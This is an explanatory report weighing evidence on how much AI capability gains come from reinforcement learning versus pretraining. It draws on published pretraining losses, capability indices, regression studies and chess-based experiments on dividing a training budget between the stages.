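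Some bits of information are also more useful than others. Much of the information in web text is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while the result of an attempt is nearly always relevant to the task. Ord makes this point too and says the argument from information may therefore "carry a lot less weight" than it first seems to.

Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches a narrow set of skills deeply. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody targeted, whereas RL mostly improves it on the tasks developers chose. Transfer results from Cheng and colleagues partly support this. RL on mathematics reliably improved mathematics scores, but it moved the Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks. If that pattern holds for larger models, developers will need RL problems from every field in which they want progress.

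### How much compute a given gain takes

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used OpenAI's own charts to estimate how much its models gained from more RL compute. The reasoning model o1's score on the AIME math exam rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. It rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer before answering. The RL line was half as steep, so Ord concluded that RL compute would have to grow about 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A chart for the next model, o3, showed a similar slope.

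Ord then combined this with earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By this estimate, matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much RL compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a few points read off charts are not enough evidence for such a figure, and that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100 and the factor of a million to 1,000. But Khatri and colleagues' experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so the same improvement may not be available at the frontier.

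Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, an exchange rate between RL and inference compute is meaningless.

Much of the benefit of RL still depends on longer reasoning, but the amount of reasoning needed for a given score can fall. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. RL can itself shorten the reasoning. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again.

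### RL compute at the frontier

Frontier developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, but the available figures show very fast growth from a small start. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. OpenAI's chart did not specify the kind of compute, but Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly RL compute.

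The absolute amounts of RL compute are less clear. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero, the version trained without SFT, at 3.75%. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%, but both were first trained on other reasoning models' solutions. A strong reasoning score therefore doesn't reliably show how much RL a developer used.

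xAI went much further with Grok 4 in July 2025. A chart in its launch video, which Ord reproduces, showed about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far from it.

Disclosures from 2026 suggest that RL compute kept growing. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the agency Digital Applied, Cursor increased RL 20-fold for its coding model Composer 1.5 while keeping the same base, and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining that base. The article presents this as the new norm at frontier labs, but one specialised coding model is not enough to establish that. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also describe the labs as intent on scaling RL and credit it with the major recent gains. In August, Meta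 said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, but that wording doesn't give the size of the increase.

### Why the growth has to slow

RL compute can grow faster than a developer's total training compute only while RL is a small part of it. According to Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models, total training compute grows about fourfold a year. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training compute and uses one for RL. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, RL would need 10 of about 159 units after four months and 100 of about 252 after eight. After a year it would need 1,000 units, but the developer would have only about 400. Even if the developer stopped pretraining and used all its training compute for RL, RL compute could then grow only about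 fourfold a year.

The compute needed for each tenfold increase in RL also changes. Ord illustrates this with the total compute for pretraining and RL, and the table extends the calculation with pretraining held fixed.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Resulting increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |

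If pass rates follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis, each row brings the same improvement, but the first requires only 9% more compute and the last requires 450% more. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from RL.

Developers may run short of suitable problems for RL before they run short of compute. RL needs many varied problems with reliable checks, and Epoch AI notes that developers may struggle to find or create enough of them, especially outside mathematics and coding. Developers also have to run many experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives these difficulties, along with pressure from competitors, as the reason OpenAI did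 not scale up post-training enough for GPT-5 to match GPT-4.5's training compute.

Epoch AI thinks better data and algorithms may account for much of the improvement in reasoning models so far, so slower growth in compute would not necessarily slow progress equally. For example, Khatri and colleagues raised the asymptote of an early recipe by nine points with a precision fix, without adding training problems.

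## Did reasoning models stop improving when pretraining slowed?

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, while the company's use of RL grew many times over. This is roughly a natural experiment. If the base model tightly limits what RL can achieve, OpenAI's finished models should have stopped improving soon after their bases did, but they improved faster than before. But in 2026 the loss fell steeply just as the models began to produce major results in mathematics, which is some of the best evidence that pretraining is important.

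### Why people thought pretraining was slowing

By late 2024, many people in the industry believed developers were running out of training text. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated that year that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining in its current form would end because the internet isn't growing as computing power increases. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for its next flagship model, and that each had fallen short of the researchers' hopes.

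GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the worry. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model yet, charged developers $75 per million input tokens (30 times the price of GPT-4o), and stopped offering it to them within five months. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4.5 has an ECI score of 138, compared with 141 for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model released a month earlier.

Raschka says that pretraining never plateaued and only became the boring part of the work as attention moved to RL. Pretraining can improve even when loss stays flat. GPT-4o had almost the same loss as GPT-4, but OpenAI launched it at a sixth of GPT-4's input price, which suggests that the company had learned to get an equally good base from a cheaper model. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which would reveal such gains.

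Measured by loss, the base model's quality stayed roughly constant while RL grew. Why the loss stayed flat matters less for the ceiling question.

### The loss figures

Developers normally keep their pretraining losses secret. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to support a proposal for shared safety limits based partly on loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's reply for Anthropic by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more exact figures for later models.

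The table sets these losses beside two measures of ability, Epoch AI's public ECI and AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the same index.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 126 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 129 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 143 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 138 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147 | 149 |
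| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | – | 176.4 |

OpenAI also measured a loss of 0.732 for a model it had not released.

These differences are larger than they look. The loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o's base is equivalent to choosing among 2.47 equally likely tokens, and the newer base's loss of 0.761 is equivalent to choosing among 2.14. If both models split the text into the same tokens, the newer base would assign a typical 100-token passage about 1.6 million times as much probability as the older one would.

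Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, joined at a break point, to the 13 released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

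Even the slow early rate overstates how fast the loss fell between 2023 and 2025, because most of the decline came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The loss fell by only about 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, a period of a little over two years. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

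### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan used the same figures to argue that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ranking these four models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first and show almost no difference among the other three.

Kaplan argued against a competitor's proposal using that competitor's models, scored on Anthropic's own index, so an outside check is useful. His comparison also holds on Epoch AI's public index, where the gap is 14 points between GPT-4o and o1 and 9 points between GPT-4.5 and o3. The 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 (135 to 139) and o3 (145 to 149) do not overlap.

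However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 write long reasoning before they answer, so the gaps also include the effect of extra computation at answer time. The two effects are hard to separate because RL taught o1 and o3 to use long reasoning well.

Anthropic's Sonnet models give a rough idea of how much of the improvement came with long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Epoch AI classes only the last as a reasoning model. The update without long reasoning added about 3 points, and the one that introduced it added nearly 8. On the public ECI, the gains were 4.3 and 7.5 points.

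DeepSeek's models show a similar pattern, and here outsiders know the models share a base. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the ECI. Its March 2025 update, which still answered without long reasoning, scored 137. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, scored 140, and its May 2025 update scored 142. RL was not the only change between these models, but none of the later ones needed a new round of pretraining.

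If the practical ceiling claim means that the strength of the base model closely determines the strength of the finished model, then large differences in ability at nearly the same loss count against it. These differences do not show that RL has no limit, because OpenAI's 2023 base model may have had a great deal of unused potential that RL brought out over the next two years.

If that potential had been running low by the end of 2025, each new model should have brought a smaller gain. OpenAI's ECI score shows a faint sign of this. It rose about 13 points a year from o1 to o3, and 9 to 10 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, after the loss had begun to fall, the rate was back above 13. But most of these scores are uncertain by one to three points in either direction, so the whole pattern could be due to chance.

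### The faster trend in the ECI

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to the end of 2025, found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, with the change dated to April 2024. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Growth in this time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024.

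Epoch AI also compared several ways of fitting the data on four measures of progress. Three showed an acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. They show a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The distinction matters for forecasts because a developer can introduce long reasoning only once, while the steeper trend could continue.

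Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

The link with reasoning models is less firm than the two slopes suggest. The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so either the estimate is too early or something else had already begun to help. Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points a year include any gains from better base models as well as those from RL and longer answers.

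Epoch AI fitted its trend line to record-setting models up to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. If the steep fall in OpenAI's loss had produced an equally steep rise in ability, later models should have scored well above the line. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, but no released model had beaten Fable 5's score. The data predates GPT-6 Astra and its successors, which have the lowest losses, so it cannot rule out a later jump.

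### Anthropic's later acceleration

Improvement sped up at different times at different companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026.

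Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that speed up research. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause: Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, which is consistent with both adopting the same new method at different times.

Anthropic's own loss figures show that its base models were improving over the same period, which complicates this account. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 lists.

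| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
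| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic used different test text from OpenAI, so a Claude loss of 0.25 isn't necessarily better than a GPT loss of 0.76. The AECI scores aren't a fair comparison of the two companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

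Among the seven models from 2026, lower loss correlates strongly with higher ability (about −0.95), and each drop of 0.01 in loss accompanies a gain of between 5 and 6 points. Supporters of a practical ceiling would expect this. But the later models also had later RL, so the correlation cannot show whether the lower loss or the RL caused the gains. Some pairs also break the pattern. Fable 5.1 gained almost 5 points over Fable 5 while its loss fell by only 0.002, and Opus 5.5 outscored the unreleased August model despite a higher loss.

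Anthropic's curve also bends less than OpenAI's. METR judges that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The loss of Anthropic's best released model fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 in the autumn, a rate of at most about 0.03 a year. The average rate since Claude 1 is about 0.02 a year, so improvement in the released models sped up only slightly, if at all, after April. The unreleased models improved faster, with loss falling from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November.

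### Separating loss from time

Open-weight models allow a more systematic test because anyone can download their parameters and measure the base model's loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models with known bases and ECI scores, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers.

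The regression predicts a model's score from two things:

ECI ≈ a − b · L + c · t.

L is the loss of the base model, t is the finished model's release date, and a, b and c are the values that best fit the 19 scores. The relevant value here is c, the yearly gain for models whose bases are equally good, which was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

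Ivanov then divided this by the growth of the best open-weight score, 13.3 points a year, and got 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. So about half of the improvement in open models would have happened with no improvement in pretraining loss, and the other half coincided with better base models.

This estimate fits neither extreme view. The value of c should be close to zero if pretraining set a tight ceiling, and should account for nearly all 13.3 points if the base model hardly mattered.

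The half of the improvement that happened at constant loss came from longer reasoning, better fine-tuning data and distillation as well as RL. Developers of open models can distil from closed models that are ahead of theirs. A company at the frontier has no better model to distil from, so its gains at constant loss might be smaller, but OpenAI's ECI score rose by more than 10 points in just under a year, from o1 to GPT-5.2, at a nearly constant loss.

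Nineteen models is also a small sample for a regression that has to separate the effect of being newer from the effect of having a better base, since newer models tend to have better bases. Restricting the data to a single developer changed the estimate noticeably, though 52% stayed within the margin of error in every variation Ivanov tried. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models, especially if a limit on loss forced developers to put all their effort into post-training.

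### The breakthroughs of 2026

The strongest evidence for pretraining comes from models' results after the loss began to fall. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. In early December, OpenAI said that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to a Techkoll headline. OpenAI had applied RL for well over a year to bases with a loss of about 0.90, and those models had produced nothing comparable.

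Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted, the loss would reach 0.70 in two to three months.

A better base model could plausibly matter more for research than for ordinary tests. Small gains in reliability compound over the steps of a long proof, as they do in agents' tasks, so a slightly better base may solve a problem that was previously out of reach often enough for RL to reinforce the successes. An index made from existing benchmarks may barely rise, because few of its questions require the ability to do original research.

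The timing alone cannot prove this, because RL, the length of reasoning and the software around the models all changed along with the base models. A model may also use far more computation on an open problem than on a benchmark. OpenAI identified the loss threshold of 0.76 after the results came in, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 would be a better test if he specified the abilities in advance.

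OpenAI could run a more direct test by applying its current RL to o3's base model and giving the resulting model as much time on the same math problems as GPT-6.2 Astra had. If that model solved none of them, the better base would have been necessary. If it solved some of them using more compute, the better base would have saved compute but not been essential.

### Doubts about the loss curve

The most serious objection is that OpenAI measured all its losses on code from its own codebase. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they may have become better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov attributes this criticism to Toby Ord. Any AI-written code in the test set would add to the problem, because a new model could be unusually good at predicting the output of closely related models.

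Ivanov's measurements partly address the objection. Ivanov measured losses on three datasets each of web pages, code and miscellaneous text. Losses on the three groups correlated strongly, and the 52% estimate hardly depended on which group Ivanov used. A model that predicts code well therefore usually predicts other text well. But losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly, and OpenAI's chart relies on only one dataset. The models Ivanov tested also come from companies that may not have shifted toward code as sharply as OpenAI did.

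The objection applies mainly to the drop in 2026. If OpenAI was already adding more code to its training data before then, a flat loss on code between 2023 and 2025 would mean that the models' predictions of other text had improved even less.

Tokenizers affect the earlier years more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o uses a newer one with a larger vocabulary. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this change. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old scale. In that case, GPT-4o's base was clearly better than GPT-4's, and the flat stretch began a year later than it seems. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would not change, since all three use the newer tokenizer.

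OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data. Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may result from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely. Anthropic's curve offers some evidence that the improvement is real, because it comes from different text and also falls in 2026. But it bends less, so the size of OpenAI's acceleration remains in doubt.

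### Why ability did not bend with the loss

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026, which is puzzling if the fall in loss is real. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises.

A model's score seems to depend on how well its base model predicts each token, which the loss measures, and on how effectively it uses a large number of output tokens, for example by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Neither index limits how much a model writes, so progress in either ability can raise the score.

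On this account, OpenAI's models improved during 2024 and 2025 mainly by making better use of long outputs, which raised their scores while the loss stayed flat. In 2026, more of the improvement came from better prediction. But for the overall trend to stay straight, gains from long outputs must have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI had moved researchers and compute from improving the use of long outputs to improving prediction.

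Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are distinct. Pachocki observes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. If the explanation is right, scores on tests that forbid written reasoning should improve sharply in early 2026, while scores on tests that allow it should follow the old trend.

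METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Equal steps on these scales also may not represent equal steps in ability, so a real acceleration could look like a straight line on the ECI, and the code-only loss could exaggerate one.

### What changed in 2026

Even a real bend might have causes largely unrelated to how much ordinary pretraining compute helps. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one source of improvement that outsiders rarely notice. A new architecture could be another cause. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped network passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation per token without more parameters. A change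 like this could lower the loss sharply once and then stop helping.

AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. The assessors add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Todd, writing earlier that year, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

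Part of the bend in OpenAI's curve may come from the company returning to pretraining after neglecting it. A company that put most of its effort into RL for two years could have left many improvements to pretraining untried, and would then have made fast progress when it came back to them. Anthropic's steadier curve fits this explanation, since a company that kept improving its base models would have had less to catch up on.

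Larger training runs do not seem to be the main explanation for recent gains at Anthropic, though they are the explanation that would matter most for dividing a budget. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less, according to Kaplan's article as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains in ability. If the same is true at OpenAI, the falling loss mostly reflects better methods, so it does not show how much further the loss would fall if a developer kept the same methods and paid for more compute.

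## How should a fixed training budget be divided between the stages?

Researchers have to fix the total compute and vary the split to find out how much an extra unit helps in each stage. More pretraining gives RL a better starting model but leaves less compute for rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues counted 10 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token and 6 for each ordinary training token. At those rates, eight rollouts of 10,000 tokens on one problem take as much compute as pretraining on about 133,000 tokens. Both kinds of token take more compute in a larger model, so a developer with a fixed budget who chooses a larger model has compute for fewer pretraining tokens and fewer rollouts.

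At the best split, adding a little compute to either stage would improve the finished model equally. The allocation claim, that extra compute does more good in pretraining, is therefore true only for a developer who already gives RL more than its best share.

### A small version of the whole pipeline

Searching for the best split means training dozens of models from scratch, and few groups can afford to do that with ordinary language models. Shen and colleagues used chess instead, because small models can play it reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary had 81 tokens, and each move was written as four tokens.

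SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a game, in moves rather than words, before choosing one. In RL, the models solved puzzles with a single best move at each turn, earning a reward of 1 for finding every move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with 8 to 11 different amounts of compute for each size. Every model got the same SFT and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL.

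Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. The absolute rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 after 10²⁰. If RL could make up for a weak base model, the correlation should have weakened. The models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues also estimated the final score for the 20-million-parameter models, the only ones whose RL runs came close to levelling off. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. These results support the practical ceiling claim, at least in chess.

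### The joint law

Shen and colleagues combined these patterns in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the finished model solves with one attempt. L is the pretraining loss on unseen human games, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score the model would reach if C_RL equaled C_ref. The slope g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

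The fitted curve for the first term is

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L).

The slope is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. It equals a constant plus multiples of log₁₀ T and log₁₀ N, where T is the number of pretraining tokens and N is the model size. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, the multiplier for log₁₀ T stayed between 0.016 and 0.019. Ten times as many pretraining tokens therefore add about 1.7 percentage points to the slope. Model size had a smaller effect.

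To score a recipe without training it, they also need to predict the loss. They used a form that DeepMind introduced with its Chinchilla model in 2022:

L = 0.412 + A / N^0.401 + B / T^0.679.

The first number is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. A and B are fitted constants.

### One budget, five splits

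Suppose a developer has 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 200 million parameters. SFT takes less than 1% of this, so we can ignore it. If pretraining gets 60% of the budget, it covers 25 billion tokens. For illustration, assume that the loss after pretraining is 0.480, that limited data accounts for 0.030 of it, and that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points. The rest of the calculation uses the fitted coefficients.

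If RL's share of the compute is cut to 20%, pretraining gets 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough for 33.3 billion tokens. The data part of the loss falls to 0.030 × (25 / 33.3)^0.679, or about 0.025, which makes the total loss 0.475. According to f(L), the model would solve 32.3% of the puzzles with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. It gets a tenth of that, so the formula subtracts one slope, which is now 5.2 points because of the extra tokens. The predicted score is 27.1%.

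| RL's share of the budget | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining loss | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5 billion | 0.473 | 26.1% |
| 20% | 33.3 billion | 0.475 | 27.1% |
| 30% | 29.2 billion | 0.477 | 27.2% |
| 40% | 25.0 billion | 0.480 | 26.9% |
| 60% | 16.7 billion | 0.490 | 24.8% |

Any share from 20% to 40% gives nearly the same result, so a developer doesn't need to find the optimum exactly. The optimum is also sensitive to how much RL helps. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 3 points instead of 5, the best of these five shares would be 20%.

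### RL's best share rises with the budget

Shen and colleagues ran this kind of search over model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and total budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. As the budget grew, larger models became the best choice, and the best share of the budget for RL rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. They too found that scores were nearly flat around the optimum, but the whole range of good shares rose.

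The completed runs show the same trend without using the formula. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the base model was too weak for extra RL to make up for lost pretraining. At large budgets, the gains from further pretraining had shrunk enough that RL was the better use of compute.

Pretraining compute can still grow substantially as RL's share rises. If a budget grows tenfold while RL's share goes from 20% to 28%, pretraining compute grows ninefold and RL compute 14-fold. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to what the Chinchilla form gives for pretraining alone. A developer following these results would therefore set aside RL's share, then choose the model size and token count for the remaining compute in the usual way.

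### The answer changes with 16 attempts

All these shares are for pass@1. For pass@16, extra pretraining often helped more than spending the same compute on RL. RL raised pass@16 for the 20-million-parameter model, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. A developer whose system can generate many answers and check them should therefore spend a larger share of compute on pretraining than a developer whose users see a single answer.

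To see why, Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 50-million-parameter model gave to each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked highly.

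In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After SFT and RL, the right move was the most likely, although a different wrong move still had a substantial probability. Sharpening all positions by the same factor would not produce this reversal, and it explained only about 17% of the change in move probabilities during RL. The written reasoning came to include more candidate moves but hardly became any deeper, and the models still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

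### Does the pattern hold for language?

Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on a language model with about a billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions during pretraining. They trained each version with the same SFT on worked solutions and then RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As before, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster.

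This check covers the two relationships behind the law, but it uses only one model size and doesn't search for the best split. The percentages from chess may not apply to language. Doubling the tokens removes 38% of the data part of the loss in chess but only about 18% in language (the exponents are 0.68 and about 0.28).

### Why the law can't set a frontier budget

The law's straight line approximates only the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues warn against treating the line as evidence of unlimited gains.

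At frontier budgets, the law predicts impossible scores. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,000 times the largest budget in the chess search. For a large model whose loss is close to the floor of 0.412, f(L) is about 68%. With the slope from the example above, adjusted for 10 trillion pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute would add 9.4 points. The predicted score would pass 100% at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of RL, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of R1's RL compute.

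The formula also gives RL a growing share as budgets increase, because lower loss can raise f(L) only up to a limit, while the RL term has no limit. The rising share in the actual runs is evidence for this trend, but an extrapolation far beyond them would partly reflect the choice of formula. Even a small extrapolation was less accurate. When Shen and colleagues fitted the law without the 680-million-parameter models and then used it to predict those models' scores, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes.

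RL's best share may not keep rising as the total budget grows. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a mathematical model simple enough to optimise all three stages together. Pretraining learns which features of the data matter, SFT corrects single decisions using labels that are sometimes wrong, and RL gives a reward only when six decisions in a row are right. In the best split, pretraining always got the largest share, and RL's share first rose with the total budget and then fell.

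In this model, longer SFT gets RL past its early plateau and raises the level RL eventually reaches, so more SFT is worthwhile at larger budgets. Shen and colleagues kept SFT fixed, so their search could not have found this effect. Patel and colleagues' networks have one layer and make independent decisions, so their result is a reason to be cautious about the chess trend, but it doesn't predict how language models will behave.

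### Diminishing returns at every stage

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, to see how each stage affects the next. They varied pretraining from 10 billion to 320 billion tokens of educational web text and followed it with midtraining on mathematics, then SFT and RL. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems after 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

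| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% |

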